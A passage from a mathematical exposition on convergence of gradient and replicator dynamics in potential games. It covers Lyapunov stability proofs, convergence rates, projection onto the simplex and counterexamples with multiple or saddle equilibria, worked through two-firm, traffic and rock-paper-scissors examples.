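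For functions other than the potential, the rate of change usually satisfies only an inequality. *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* (2026) studies the same process in auctions and gives a lower bound on the rate of change of functions whose gradients never point out of the feasible set. The potential's gradient may point out of the set, but the identity above still holds because the players project this same gradient.

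### The gap below the maximum

Let x* be a maximiser of P, which exists because P is continuous on a closed and bounded set. Our Lyapunov function will be the gap

L(x) = P(x*) − P(x).

L also limits what any player could gain by deviating, since that gain equals the resulting rise in P.

We now need to show that P cannot stall below its maximum. A dome never rises above its tangent plane, so

L ≤ ∇P(x)·(x* − x) = ẋ·(x* − x) + n·(x* − x) ≤ ẋ·(x* − x) ≤ |ẋ|D.

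The second inequality holds because the normal term it drops cannot be positive, and the third because x* is at most D from x. When the gap L is large, the speed must be too, since |ẋ| ≥ L/D. At a rest point the speed is zero, so L = 0. Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point and therefore maximises P.

Since L falls exactly as fast as P rises,

dL/dt = −|ẋ|² ≤ −L²/D².

So while L is at least ε, it falls at a rate of at least ε²/D². This is the fixed positive rate of descent that a Lyapunov argument requires, and jumps in velocity do not affect it.

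To find how quickly the gap closes, we look at 1/L, whose derivative is −(dL/dt)/L² ≥ 1/D². Hence 1/L(t) ≥ 1/L(0) + t/D², so L(t) ≤ D²/t. If L reaches zero at a finite time, it stays there.

Because P is strictly concave, x* is its only maximiser. If there were a second, P would be higher still at the midpoint between them, which is impossible. So x* is also the only minimiser of L. Together with the rate of descent just found, this means L meets every condition of the general Lyapunov argument, so the equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable.

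Peypouquet and Sorin give a sharper bound, which also follows from the chain of inequalities above. Half the squared distance to x* changes at the rate (x − x*)·ẋ, which is at most −L. The integral of L over time is therefore at most |x(0) − x*|²/2. Because L never rises,

L(t) ≤ |x(0) − x*|²/(2t).

After time t, then, no player could gain more than |x(0) − x*|²/(2t) by deviating. The gap L(t) eventually falls faster than 1/t. The integral of L over all time is finite, so its integral from t/2 to t tends to zero. That integral is at least (t/2)L(t), so tL(t) also tends to zero.

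No higher fixed power of 1/t works for all strictly concave potentials. Suppose a single player has payoff −xᵖ on the interval from −1 to 1, where p is an even number greater than 2, and starts at x = 1. The velocity is −pxᵖ⁻¹, which gives

L(t) = (1 + p(p − 2)t)^{−p/(p−2)}.

For p = 4, the gap falls as 1/t². For p = 100, it falls only as 1/t^1.02, because the payoff is almost flat near its peak.

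### Exponential convergence when the peak is curved

Convergence is much faster if the dome curves by at least a minimum amount everywhere. P is strongly concave with constant μ > 0 if, for all feasible x and z,

P(z) ≤ P(x) + ∇P(x)·(z − x) − (μ/2)|z − x|².

Let r be the distance from x to x*. The chain of inequalities now gives L ≤ |ẋ|r − μr²/2. Over all r, the right side is largest at r = |ẋ|/μ, where it equals |ẋ|²/(2μ). So |ẋ|² ≥ 2μL, which makes dL/dt ≤ −2μL and

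L(t) ≤ L(0)e^{−2μt}.

Strong concavity also implies that L ≥ μr²/2, because ∇P(x*)·(x − x*) ≤ 0 for every feasible x. The distance to equilibrium is therefore at most a constant multiple of e^{−μt}.

The inequality |ẋ|² ≥ 2μL is a version of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality from optimisation, and the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality can hold without concavity. *Learning Global Equilibria in Non-Concave Prospect Theoretic Games* (2026) uses another constrained version in a weighted potential game whose players evaluate outcomes according to prospect theory.

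In the two-firm game, μ = 1. Let a = x − 5/6 and b = y − 5/6 be the deviations of the firms' shares from equilibrium. Substituting into P gives L = 2a² + 2b² + 2ab. Firm 1's strategy is really the pair (x, 1 − x), so a deviation of a moves it by √2|a|, and the squared distance to equilibrium is r² = 2a² + 2b². Then L − r²/2 = (a + b)², which is never negative and is zero when a = −b. Because P is quadratic, its curvature is the same everywhere, so μ is exactly 1. (The figure of 2 in the previous section measured curvature per unit of share, not per unit of distance on the simplex.)

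Inside the feasible set, the velocities are da/dt = −2a − b and db/dt = −a − 2b. Adding them shows that a + b shrinks as e^{−3t}, and subtracting them shows that a − b shrinks as e^{−t}. Since L = (3(a + b)² + (a − b)²)/2, the gap is a weighted sum of e^{−6t} and e^{−2t}.

Suppose firm 1 starts at x = 1/2 and firm 2 at its equilibrium share, y = 5/6. Firm 2 does not stay there. Firm 1 is supplying too little to market 1, so firm 2 raises its own share to about 0.90 before returning to 5/6. Neither share reaches 0 or 1, so the interior formulas hold throughout, and

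L(t) = (1/6)e^{−6t} + (1/18)e^{−2t}.

Each firm's simplex has length √2, so D² = 2 + 2 = 4. The initial squared distance to equilibrium is 2/9. The table compares the actual gap with the three bounds.

| Time t | Actual gap | L(0)e^{−2t} | Initial squared distance/(2t) | 1/(1/L(0) + t/D²) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.2222 | 0.2222 | none | 0.2222 |
| 1 | 0.0079 | 0.0301 | 0.1111 | 0.2105 |
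| 2 | 0.0010 | 0.0041 | 0.0556 | 0.2000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.0006 | 0.0370 | 0.1905 |

The bounds that use only concavity are very loose here. The exponential bound decays at the right rate, since the ratio of the actual gap to the bound tends to one quarter. If the firms' initial deviations are equal and opposite, the e^{−6t} term vanishes and the exponential bound is exact.

### What each assumption contributes

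With an exact potential P, gradient adjustment satisfies dP/dt = |ẋ|². Without a potential, having each payoff concave in that player's own strategy is not enough for global stability. For example, if the two players' payoffs are −xy and xy, play circles the origin forever. Peypouquet and Sorin point out that the average position along such a path still converges to the rest point.

Constraints can also destroy stability in a game without a potential. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Agentic Markets*, reproduce an example in which every path of an unconstrained process converges to a rest point at the corner of a wedge. If the players must stay inside the wedge, the projected velocity along one edge carries them away from the corner. A jointly concave potential rules this out, because a corner that maximises P without the constraints still maximises P inside the wedge, and the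 proof applies to any convex feasible set.

A jointly concave P makes every payoff own-concave, which in turn makes every rest point a Nash equilibrium. The theorem therefore does not need to assume own-concavity separately. The converse is false, because a game with own-concave payoffs can have a potential with several peaks.

Joint concavity links the gap between P and its maximum to the speed of adjustment. Without it, P still rises, but play can stop at a point where P is far below its maximum. For population games, Sandholm proves that a wide class of adjustment processes increases the potential and leads to Nash equilibria from every starting point, but some of those equilibria may not maximise the potential.

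The proof uses strict concavity only to make the maximiser unique, and a concave potential can have a unique maximiser without being strictly concave. For example, the payoff x on the interval from 0 to 1 is linear, so it is concave but not strictly concave. Its only maximiser is x = 1, which every path reaches in finite time.

A maximiser exists because the feasible set is closed and bounded. On the whole real line, the payoff −e^{−x} is strictly concave but has no maximum, so the player's strategy increases without bound.

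### Players who adjust at different speeds

The theorem does not require everyone to adjust equally fast. Suppose player i multiplies its projected payoff gradient pᵢ by a constant cᵢ > 0, so that ẋᵢ = cᵢpᵢ, and let c be the smallest of these constants. Then

dP/dt = Σᵢ cᵢ|pᵢ|² ≥ c Σᵢ |pᵢ|².

The bound on the gap uses the projected gradients, so it still holds with pᵢ in place of ẋᵢ. This gives dL/dt ≤ −cL²/D², or dL/dt ≤ −2cμL if P is strongly concave. Both bounds depend on the slowest player, because c is the smallest cᵢ. The uniqueness proof also still works if we divide player i's squared distance by cᵢ before summing.

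For example, if firm 2 adjusts four times as fast as firm 1, the deviations follow da/dt = −2a − b and db/dt = −4a − 8b. The firms still converge to the same equilibrium, but along a different path. The two decay rates are about 1.39 and 8.61, instead of 1 and 3, so the gap eventually falls at a rate of about 2.79, above the guaranteed 2.

The same calculation covers weighted potential games, where the weights act as speeds. Sorin and Wan let each player's positive factor vary with the profile. The bounds on L still hold if the factors stay above some c > 0, but distances between paths may grow.

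Such varying factors arise whenever we rescale payoffs. *Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback* (2026) shows that replacing a player's payoff with an increasing function of it preserves the player's preferences but changes how fast the player adjusts relative to the others, which can change the joint path. With a single decision-maker, only the timing would change. To make paths independent of the payoff scale, the paper gives every player's non-zero gradient the same length. Under suitable conditions, an ordinal potential is still a Lyapunov function for this process.

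### The usual route through LaSalle's principle

Many convergence proofs use LaSalle's invariance principle. It applies when no path leaves a closed and bounded set and a smooth function never increases along any path in that set. Let E be the part of the set where the function's rate of change along paths is zero. Then every path in the set approaches the largest invariant subset of E, where "invariant" means that paths starting in the subset stay in it. For gradient adjustment with a potential, E is the set of rest points. Gadjov and Pavel (2017), in *A Passivity-Based Approach to Nash Equilibrium Seeking over Networks*, use the principle for gradient play without constraints, with squared distance to equilibrium as the function.

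The standard version of LaSalle's principle assumes continuous velocities. Cherukuri, Mallada and Cortés (2015), in *Asymptotic convergence of constrained primal-dual dynamics*, found a flaw in an earlier proof that tried to avoid this assumption. They studied a process in which a variable x follows a gradient upward while λ, the multiplier on a constraint, adjusts but cannot fall below zero. The earlier proof treated this process as a system that switches between two modes, with λ held at zero in one and free to move in the other. It used a version of LaSalle's principle that requires paths that start close together to switch modes at nearly the same times.

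Cherukuri and colleagues show that this can fail when the problem is to maximise −(x − 5)² subject to x² ≤ 1. One path touches λ = 0 for a single instant and never switches mode. Paths that start arbitrarily close to it stay close in position, but they reach λ = 0 earlier, slide along it for a while and then leave, so the switching times do not stay close.

Their own proof uses a version of the principle for discontinuous velocities. It requires that each starting point have a unique path and that the limit points of each path form an invariant set. Both conditions hold for gradient adjustment with a smooth potential, since paths depend continuously on where they start. This version also replaces E by its closure, because E may not be closed when the velocity is discontinuous. With a concave potential, E is already closed, since the rest points are the maximisers of P, which form a closed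 set.

LaSalle's principle therefore applies, but the direct proof is simpler. It integrates an inequality that holds at almost every moment, and it gives a rate of convergence, which LaSalle's principle does not. LaSalle's principle, however, does not need concavity, so it shows that paths approach the set of rest points even when the potential has several peaks.

### Potentials with many maximisers

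If P is concave but not strictly concave, it may have infinitely many maximisers, which form a convex set. The bounds on L still hold, so play approaches this set. Ronald Bruck proved in 1975 that each path converges to a single maximiser when the potential is concave. Without concavity, a gradient path can drift along the set of maximisers forever.

Half the squared distance from the path to any maximiser z changes at a rate of at most −L, so the path never moves farther from z. When the feasible set is closed and bounded, the path also comes arbitrarily close to some profile x̄ at a sequence of ever later times. L tends to zero, so x̄ is a maximiser. The distance to x̄ therefore never grows, and since it becomes arbitrarily small, it tends to zero.

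Bruck's theorem also covers infinite-dimensional spaces, where bounded paths need not have limit points in the ordinary sense and convergence is weak. Peypouquet and Sorin present its key condition, demipositivity. For a potential, the condition requires that if ∇P(x)·(z − x) tends to zero along a sequence of profiles x, for some fixed maximiser z, then any weak limit of the sequence is also a maximiser. Concave P satisfies it because this inner product is at least the gap L. For the circling players, the condition fails because the corresponding product is zero everywhere, even at profiles that are not equilibria.

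In the traffic example, where drivers take street A or B and then C or D, the potential has many maximisers. Suppose the delay on each street equals its load, and the population's state moves along its payoff vector, projected onto the tangent cone. If 50% of drivers start on route AC, 10% on AD, 10% on BC and 30% on BD, the four trips take 1.2, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.8 hours. The average of these times is 1.0, so drivers leave AC and join BD at equal rates, while the numbers on AD and BC stay the same. Traffic converges to 40% on AC, 10% on AD, 10% on BC and 40% on BD.

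If the shares start at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% instead, they converge to 25% on every route. All trips take an hour in both equilibria. Each equilibrium is stable, since a path that starts nearby never moves further away, but neither is asymptotically stable, because other equilibria lie arbitrarily close to it.

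## What happens at the boundary of the simplex

The stability proof covers every convex feasible set, so it doesn't use an explicit formula for the projected velocity. On a simplex this formula is short, and we can use it to determine when a player drops an option, such as a market it supplies, and when the player takes that option up again.

### The velocity formula

Suppose a player divides a fixed total among several options, with an amount xₖ going to option k. The marginal payoff of option k, vₖ, is its entry in the player's payoff gradient. A velocity z is feasible if its entries sum to zero and no unused option has a negative entry. The projected velocity is the feasible z closest to v:

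- zₖ = vₖ − ν if option k is in use;
- zₖ = vₖ − ν or zero, whichever is larger, if option k is unused.

The number ν is the same for all options and is the only value that makes the velocities sum to zero. Because at least one option is in use, the sum falls steadily as ν rises, from arbitrarily large positive values to arbitrarily large negative ones, and so crosses zero once.

To check that z is the projection, let n = v − z be the part of the gradient that it leaves out. Each entry of n equals ν, except that an unused option with vₖ < ν has the entry vₖ. Let w be any feasible direction. Its entries sum to zero, so subtracting ν from every entry of n does not change n·w. Therefore

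n·w = Σ (vₖ − ν)wₖ, summed over the unused options with vₖ < ν.

Since wₖ ≥ 0 for unused options, no term is positive, so n lies in the normal cone. If w = z, every term is zero, so n is perpendicular to z. By Moreau's theorem, only one split of v has these properties. *The Projection Dynamic and the Geometry of Population Games* (Lahkar and Sandholm, 2008) derives the same formula by constrained optimisation, where ν is the multiplier on the fixed total.

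### A sorting procedure for ν

Lahkar and Sandholm's appendix also gives a quick way to find ν:

1. Average the marginal payoffs of the options in use.
2. Take the unused option with the highest marginal payoff. If it is above the average, add it to the group and recompute the average. Repeat with the next-highest unused option.
3. Stop when the next unused option is not above the average, or when none is left. The last average is ν.

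This works because including a number above the average raises the average but keeps it below that number. So every option added still has a marginal payoff above the final ν, and every option left out has a marginal payoff of at most ν.

For example, suppose a firm sells in markets A and B, where its marginal revenues are 5 and 1. It does not yet sell in C or D, where they would be 6 and 3.5. The average over A and B is 3. C's marginal revenue is above this average, and including C raises the average to 4. D's is below 4, so D is left out and ν = 4. The velocities are +1 in A, −3 in B, +2 in C and zero in D. The firm stays out of D for now, although marginal revenue is higher there than in B, because the supply leaving B earns more in A and C.

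Subtracting the average over all four markets and then setting D's negative velocity to zero would be wrong. The remaining velocities would sum to 0.375, so the firm would be selling more than it has.

### Marginal payoffs at rest

If the player is at rest, every option in use has the same marginal payoff, ν, and no unused option has a higher one. If each player's payoff is concave in their own strategy, a profile where this holds for every player is a Nash equilibrium.

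At such a point, ν is also the rate at which the player's payoff would increase with extra capacity. In the two-firm game, ν is 7/2 for each firm, which is the marginal revenue in both markets. If the price in market 2 were 1 − s₂ instead of 4 − s₂, the firms could be at rest with all their capacity in market 1. Marginal revenue would then be 3 in market 1 and 1 in market 2, so ν would be 3.

### A path that starts in a corner

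Suppose firm 1 starts entirely in market 1 and firm 2 entirely in market 2, so x = 1 and y = 0. This is the earlier corner start with the firms swapped, so firm 2 moves immediately and firm 1 stays at x = 1 until y passes 1/2.

As long as x stays at 1,

dy/dt = (3 − 4y)/2, so y = 0.75(1 − e^{−2t}).

If firm 1 never moved, y would approach 3/4. But y reaches 1/2 at t = ½ ln 3 ≈ 0.55, when firm 1's marginal revenue is 3.5 in both markets. Firm 1 then leaves the boundary, starting from zero speed. Writing s for the time since that moment and using the interior formulas from the previous section, we get

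x = 5/6 + ¼e^{−s} − (1/12)e^{−3s} and y = 5/6 − ¼e^{−s} − (1/12)e^{−3s}.

From here x falls and y rises, and both approach 5/6 without touching the boundary again.

| Time t | x | y | Potential P |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.295 | 3.711 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.971 | 0.652 | 4.113 |
| 2 | 0.891 | 0.774 | 4.160 |
| 4 | 0.841 | 0.825 | 4.167 |

Only firm 2 moves in the first stretch, so the potential rises by as much as firm 2's revenue, and both go from 3 to 4. Firm 1's revenue falls from 5 to 4.5 over the same period, and firm 1 could not raise it by shifting its own supply. The potential then rises from 4 to 25/6.

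A player can also drop an option and later take it up again. If firm 1 starts at x = 0.95 instead, with y = 0, it moves towards market 1 and stops supplying market 2 at t ≈ 0.11, when the velocity of x drops abruptly to zero. Firm 1 returns to market 2 when y reaches 1/2, and from then on the path follows the same curve as the one that started in the corner.

### Populations: the projection dynamic

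The same formula describes a large population if we replace marginal payoffs with the payoffs Fₖ to the strategies. Lahkar and Sandholm call the result the projection dynamic and credit it to Nagurney and Zhang's 1997 work on traffic. When every strategy is in use, each strategy's share, however small, grows at a rate equal to the strategy's payoff minus the unweighted average of all the payoffs.

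This is odd behavior for a crowd, so Lahkar and Sandholm looked for a rule of individual choice that would produce it. In their model, agents reconsider a strategy at a rate inversely proportional to its popularity, which they call "revision driven by insecurity". For example, an agent might sample other people until it meets someone using its own strategy, becoming more inclined to reconsider with each draw. This takes 1/xᵢ draws on average if a share xᵢ of the population uses the strategy. The total outflow from a strategy therefore does not shrink as the strategy becomes rare, so its share can reach zero in finite time. A firm dividing its capacity does not need such a rule, because a single decision-maker controls all the shares.

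In rock-paper-scissors, strategies can disappear and later return. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1, and nobody plays rock. Scissors gains on paper, and rock's payoff exceeds the average of the other two once more than half the population plays scissors. The path therefore follows the edge of the triangle to its midpoint, then enters the interior. When a win is worth 2 and a loss −3, Lahkar and Sandholm find that every path except the one resting at the equilibrium joins a single closed loop. The loop alternates between the edges and the interior, so each strategy keeps disappearing and returning forever.

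Even a strategy that is always worse than another can survive in this way. *The Projection Dynamic and the Replicator Dynamic* (Sandholm, Dokumacı and Lahkar, 2008) adds a fourth strategy to this second game, "Twin", a copy of scissors whose payoff is always 0.1 lower. While all four strategies are in use, the gap between scissors' share and Twin's grows at a rate of 0.1. Once Twin's share reaches zero it cannot fall further, but scissors' share can, so the gap closes. Both then grow again from similar levels. The paper proves that nearby paths settle into a loop on which Twin's share varies between zero and about 36%.

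These games have no potential. When a game does have one, the potential rises along each path at a rate equal to the square of the path's speed, as in the games with finitely many players. Lahkar and Sandholm prove that every path then converges to a connected set of Nash equilibria. If the potential is strictly concave, that set is a single point.

This result depends on the rule for unused strategies. Daniel Friedman's linear dynamic of 1991 has the same formula in the interior, but under it an unused strategy never returns, so neither firm would ever move from x = 1, y = 0.

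### The replicator dynamic

The best-known process in evolutionary game theory has the same weakness. In the replicator dynamic, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978, it is a share's percentage growth rate that depends on payoffs. For a player whose shares sum to one,

dxₖ/dt = xₖ(vₖ − v̄), where v̄ = Σⱼ xⱼvⱼ.

Here v̄ is the average of the vₖ weighted by each option's share, whereas gradient adjustment in the interior subtracts their unweighted average. In a population, vₖ is the payoff to strategy k.

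Imitation leads to this equation, as Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2024) explain in *Nested Replicator Dynamics, Nested Logit Choice, and Similarity-Based Learning*. An agent meets someone at random and, if that person is doing better, copies them with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. Nobody can copy a strategy that nobody uses, so a strategy that starts at zero stays there, and one that starts above zero can approach zero but never reach it. Twin does die out under this process from any interior start, because the ratio of its share to that of scissors shrinks at a constant exponential rate of 0.1.

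An exact potential still rises. One player's contribution to its growth is Σₖ vₖxₖ(vₖ − v̄). We can replace the first vₖ by vₖ − v̄, because the terms xₖ(vₖ − v̄) sum to zero. Adding up over players gives

dP/dt = Σᵢ Σₖ xᵢₖ(vᵢₖ − v̄ᵢ)²,

the sum of the players' share-weighted variances of marginal payoff. Sorin and Wan use this calculation both for populations and for players who divide a stock. Under gradient adjustment, each player contributes the unweighted sum of (vₖ − ν)² over the options that are in use or entering.

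A weighted variance ignores options with zero weight. The replicator dynamic therefore rests wherever each player's used options have equal marginal payoffs, even if an unused option would pay more. For the two firms, the equations are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(5 − 4x − 2y) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)(5 − 2x − 4y).

The replicator dynamic has seven rest points in this game: the four corners, (1, 3/4), (3/4, 1) and (5/6, 5/6). Only (5/6, 5/6) is a Nash equilibrium. If play starts at the corner (1, 0), the replicator dynamic stays there and the potential remains at 3, while gradient adjustment moves to the Nash equilibrium, where the potential is 25/6.

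This is why Sandholm's global convergence theorem for population games has two conditions. The first is that growth rates are positively correlated with payoffs, which is enough to make the potential rise. The second is that every rest point is a Nash equilibrium. The replicator dynamic meets only the first condition.

### What an interior start guarantees

With a concave potential, the replicator dynamic does reach equilibrium from the interior. Let x* be an equilibrium, and measure the distance from it by the relative entropy

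H(x) = Σᵢ Σₖ x*ᵢₖ log(x*ᵢₖ/xᵢₖ),

summed over the options in use at x*. H is never negative. Since log xᵢₖ grows at the rate vᵢₖ − v̄ᵢ,

dH/dt = −Σᵢ vᵢ·(x*ᵢ − xᵢ) ≤ −L,

where L is again the gap between the potential and its maximum, and the inequality is the tangent-plane bound from the stability proof. L never rises, so L(t) ≤ H(x(0))/t. The bound is useful whenever H(x(0)) is finite, which requires only that each player start with some of every option it uses at equilibrium. Sorin (2021), in *Dynamics in Games*, obtains the 1/t rate for both processes from one argument, with squared distance as the measure for the projection dynamic and entropy as the measure for the replicator dynamic.

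Play that starts very close to the wrong corner can still take a long time to leave the boundary. Suppose it starts at x = 1 − ε and y = ε, with ε tiny. At first y grows like e^{3t} while 1 − x shrinks like e^{−t}, so 1 − x has fallen to about ε^{4/3} by the time y is sizeable. Play then stays near (1, 3/4) for a long time, because 1 − x grows only like e^{t/2} there. The total delay is about 3 ln(1/ε), so each tenfold reduction in ε adds nearly 7 units of time. Gradient adjustment from the same region leaves the boundary after about half a unit.

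The two processes also differ in how they approach an equilibrium on the boundary. In a simple example, a single player divides weight between two options and has payoff x, the share on the first option. Gradient adjustment reaches x = 1 in finite time, while under the replicator dynamic 1 − x decays like e^{−t}. *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) draws the same contrast in a potential game with two players and two strategies each.

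In *Distributed Learning Policies for Power Allocation in Multiple Access Channels*, Mertikopoulos, Belmega and colleagues apply the replicator dynamic to wireless transmitters that divide their power among channels. The game has an exact potential that is concave but not always strictly concave. They prove that the equilibrium is still unique for almost all channel strengths, and that a replicator scheme based on modified payoffs reaches it exponentially fast.

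They also claim the exponential rate for all finite-player games with such a potential, which is too broad. Suppose a single player has payoff −x²/2. The equilibrium is x = 0, where the unused option has the same marginal payoff as the one in use. Under the replicator dynamic, dx/dt = −x²(1 − x), so x shrinks only like 1/t. Under gradient adjustment, dx/dt = −x/2, so x shrinks exponentially.

### A different measure of distance

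Gradient adjustment climbs the potential by the steepest feasible route, which depends on how we measure the length of a step. In *Riemannian game dynamics*, Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2016) define the velocity z at each moment as the one that maximises the gain Σₖ vₖzₖ minus a penalty on motion, subject to the entries of z summing to zero.

If the penalty is ½Σₖ zₖ², the solution at an interior point is zₖ = vₖ − ν, as before. If the penalty is ½Σₖ zₖ²/xₖ, setting the derivative to zero gives zₖ = xₖ(vₖ − μ), where μ is the same for every k. The velocities must sum to zero, so μ is the weighted average v̄, and the result is the replicator dynamic.

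The second way to measure the size of a change uses the Shahshahani metric, which Shahshahani introduced in 1979 to study natural selection. It gives more weight to changes in rare options, so moving a share of 1% by one percentage point counts as much as moving a share of 25% by five. Under this metric, the replicator dynamic follows the steepest ascent of the potential, so it too is a gradient process.

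Ethan Akin found coordinates in which the Shahshahani distance becomes ordinary Euclidean distance. They replace each share xₖ with yₖ = 2√xₖ. The squares of the new coordinates sum to 4, so the simplex becomes part of a sphere of radius 2. A small change dxₖ becomes dyₖ = dxₖ/√xₖ, and its square, dxₖ²/xₖ, is the term for xₖ in the Shahshahani metric. Sandholm and colleagues prove, without differential geometry, that replicator paths in a potential game become ordinary steepest-ascent paths on this sphere.

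The new coordinates also explain the false rest points. Since xₖ = yₖ²/4, the slope of the potential in yₖ is vₖyₖ/2, which is zero when option k is unused, however large vₖ is. In the two-firm game, the potential's slope along the sphere is zero at all seven rest points, so the potential is not concave in the new geometry, although it was strictly concave in the original shares. The bound relating the gap L to the speed of adjustment also fails in this geometry, because at x = 1, y = 0 the gap is 7/6 and the speed is zero.

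## Counterexamples: potential games without a globally stable equilibrium

The potential rises whenever play moves, but gradient adjustment can have more than one rest point, in which case none of them is globally asymptotically stable.

In an exact potential game, a unique rest point is enough for global stability. Suppose the feasible set is closed and bounded, the potential P is smooth, and x* is the only rest point. P has a maximiser, and every maximiser is a rest point, so x* is the only maximiser. The gap L between P and its maximum falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of play. The Lyapunov argument therefore works if the speed has a positive lower bound outside every neighbourhood of x*.

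Suppose it had no such bound. Then some sequence of profiles outside the neighbourhood, whose speeds tend to zero, would converge to a profile x. The normal parts of their gradients would converge to ∇P(x). A limit of normal vectors is normal at the limit point, so x would be a second rest point, which contradicts the assumption.

This proof does not use concavity. If each player's payoff is concave in that player's own strategy, every rest point is a Nash equilibrium, so an equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable exactly when it is the only one in the game. The existence of a potential does not guarantee that the equilibrium is unique.

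### Own-concave payoffs and a saddle

Suppose two players choose numbers x and y between −1 and 1, and both receive

P = −x² − y² − 3xy.

Each player's payoff is concave in that player's own action, with a second derivative of −2. If one player chooses 0, the other's best response is 0, so the origin is a Nash equilibrium. But P is not jointly concave, because along the line y = −x it equals x², which rises in both directions from the origin.

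Inside the square, dx/dt = −2x − 3y and dy/dt = −3x − 2y. Adding these equations shows that x + y shrinks as e^{−5t}, and subtracting them shows that x − y grows as e^{t}. The origin is therefore a saddle, and only paths that start on the line x = y can reach it. Play that starts with x > y ends at (1, −1), and play that starts with x < y ends at (−1, 1). Both corners are Nash equilibria with P = 1, compared with P = 0 at the origin.

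The players overreact to each other. A player's best response to y is −3y/2, so if one player deviates by 0.1, the other's best response is −0.15, and the first player's best response to that is 0.225. If we replace the 3 in P with a coefficient c, P is jointly concave exactly when |c| ≤ 2, which means that a best response is never larger in absolute value than the deviation it responds to.

Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, show that a family of quadratic potentials behaves this way. They also prove that players almost never reach such an equilibrium. Their theorem assumes that the strategy space is open and convex, like the whole plane, and that each player repeatedly takes a small step along its own payoff gradient, with step sizes that may differ between players. A strict saddle is a rest point that attracts play in some directions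 and repels it in all others. Under the theorem's assumptions, the starting points from which play converges to strict saddles have zero total volume, so a random start leads to one with probability zero, even if it lies in a tiny ball around the equilibrium.

The proof relies on the stable manifold theorem. Near a saddle, the points that converge to it form a surface of lower dimension, like the line x = y above. Each step is a smooth, invertible map, so the set of starting points that eventually land on this surface also has zero volume. The theorem does not cover a square with edges, but the direct calculation gives the same answer.

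Mazumdar and colleagues conclude that in a potential game, if play converges at all, it almost surely converges to a local maximum of the potential P. This requires the extra assumption that P has no flat directions at its rest points. Suppose a single player has payoff x − sin x on the whole line. The slope, 1 − cos x, is zero at multiples of 2π and positive everywhere else. From any other start, play converges to the next multiple of 2π, which is not a local maximum because the payoff is higher just beyond it.

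A potential does rule out a worse failure, in which play is attracted to a point that some player would want to leave. For example, suppose players 1 and 2 choose any real numbers x and y and receive payoffs −x² − 2xy and y²/2 + 2xy. This game has no exact potential. Every path converges to the origin, yet player 2 would gain from any deviation there. In an exact potential game, a small deviation that benefits one player also raises P above its value at the rest point. Because P never decreases along a path, play that starts from the deviation cannot converge to the rest point, so the rest point is not asymptotically stable.

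### Mixed strategies in finite games

In a finite game, each player has a finite list of actions and can mix them with any probabilities. Each player's mixtures form a simplex, so gradient adjustment applies.

Suppose two players each choose A or B. Both receive 2 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B, and 0 otherwise. If they choose A with probabilities x and y, each expects

P = 2xy + (1 − x)(1 − y) = 1 − x − y + 3xy.

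Player 1's payoff is 2y from A and 1 − y from B. On the simplex, player 1's probability of choosing A changes at half the payoff difference, so dx/dt = (3y − 1)/2. Likewise, dy/dt = (3x − 1)/2 for player 2. The game has three equilibria: both players choose A, both choose B, or both choose A with probability 1/3.

Let a = x − 1/3 and b = y − 1/3. Then da/dt = 3b/2 and db/dt = 3a/2, so a + b grows as e^{3t/2} while a − b shrinks as e^{−3t/2}. The mixed equilibrium is another saddle, and play reaches it only from the line x + y = 2/3. Both players end up choosing A if play starts above the line and B if it starts below. The region below the line is a right triangle with two sides of length 2/3, so 2/9 of starting points in the square, or about 22%, lead to the equilibrium with a payoff of 1 instead of 2.

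The same problem affects every mixed equilibrium of a finite game with an exact potential. The expected potential is linear in each player's mixture when the others' mixtures are fixed, so its second derivatives in any one player's mixture are zero. Its Laplacian, the sum of its second derivatives over a set of perpendicular directions, is therefore also zero. This makes the expected potential harmonic, so its value at an interior point equals its average over any small sphere around that point. The point cannot be a strict maximum, because the average would then be lower.

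In the example, P equals 1 − 2x + 3x² along the line x = y, so it has a minimum at x = 1/3. Along the line x + y = 2/3, P has a maximum at the same point, with curvature equal in size and opposite in sign.

If players leave some actions unused at an equilibrium, we can apply the argument to mixtures of the actions they do use. An asymptotically stable equilibrium in a potential game must be a strict local maximum of P, so in a finite game it must be pure, meaning that every player uses a single action.

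Harmonicity also limits which games the theorem for concave potentials covers. If P is concave, its second derivative is not positive in any direction. Because P is harmonic, its second derivatives along perpendicular axes sum to zero, so they are all zero and P is linear. A finite game therefore has a jointly concave potential only if no player's payoff differences depend on what the others do.

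Some versions of the prisoner's dilemma meet this condition. Suppose two cooperators receive 2 each and two defectors receive 1 each, while a lone defector receives 3 and a lone cooperator receives 0. Defecting always yields 1 more than cooperating. If x and y are the probabilities of cooperating, then P = −x − y, and each probability falls at speed 1/2 until it reaches zero. Mutual defection is therefore globally asymptotically stable, and play reaches it within 2 units of time.

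If a lone cooperator receives −1 instead, the potential becomes −2x − 2y + xy, which is not concave. Defecting still always gives a higher payoff, so mutual defection remains the only equilibrium and is globally stable.

This limit applies when separate players each choose their own mixed strategy. In a large population, play is described by a single set of shares, the fraction of people using each strategy, so the potential can be strictly concave, as it is in many traffic models.

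### Continua of equilibria

Some games have equilibria that form a line or a larger connected set. As in the traffic example with four streets, no single equilibrium in such a set can be asymptotically stable, but the whole set may attract nearby paths.

*Stability in Games with Continua of Equilibria* (Bervoets and Faure, 2018) studies people in a network who contribute effort to a shared good. Each person benefits from their own effort and their neighbours', but bears only the cost of their own. We can scale effort so that each person wants the total effort in their neighbourhood, including their own, to be 1. Someone whose neighbours already supply at least 1 contributes nothing.

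Two linked people can split the effort in any way, so every profile (α, 1 − α) with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 is an equilibrium. Under gradient adjustment, both face the same slope and change their efforts equally, so the difference between their efforts stays the same. Play that starts at (0.2, 0.4) converges to (0.4, 0.6), and play that starts with a different difference converges to a different split.

Larger networks can have several separate sets of equilibria, some of which attract play and some of which do not. A best-response potential for the game is

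P = Σᵢ xᵢ − ½Σᵢ xᵢ² − Σ xᵢxⱼ, with the last sum over linked pairs.

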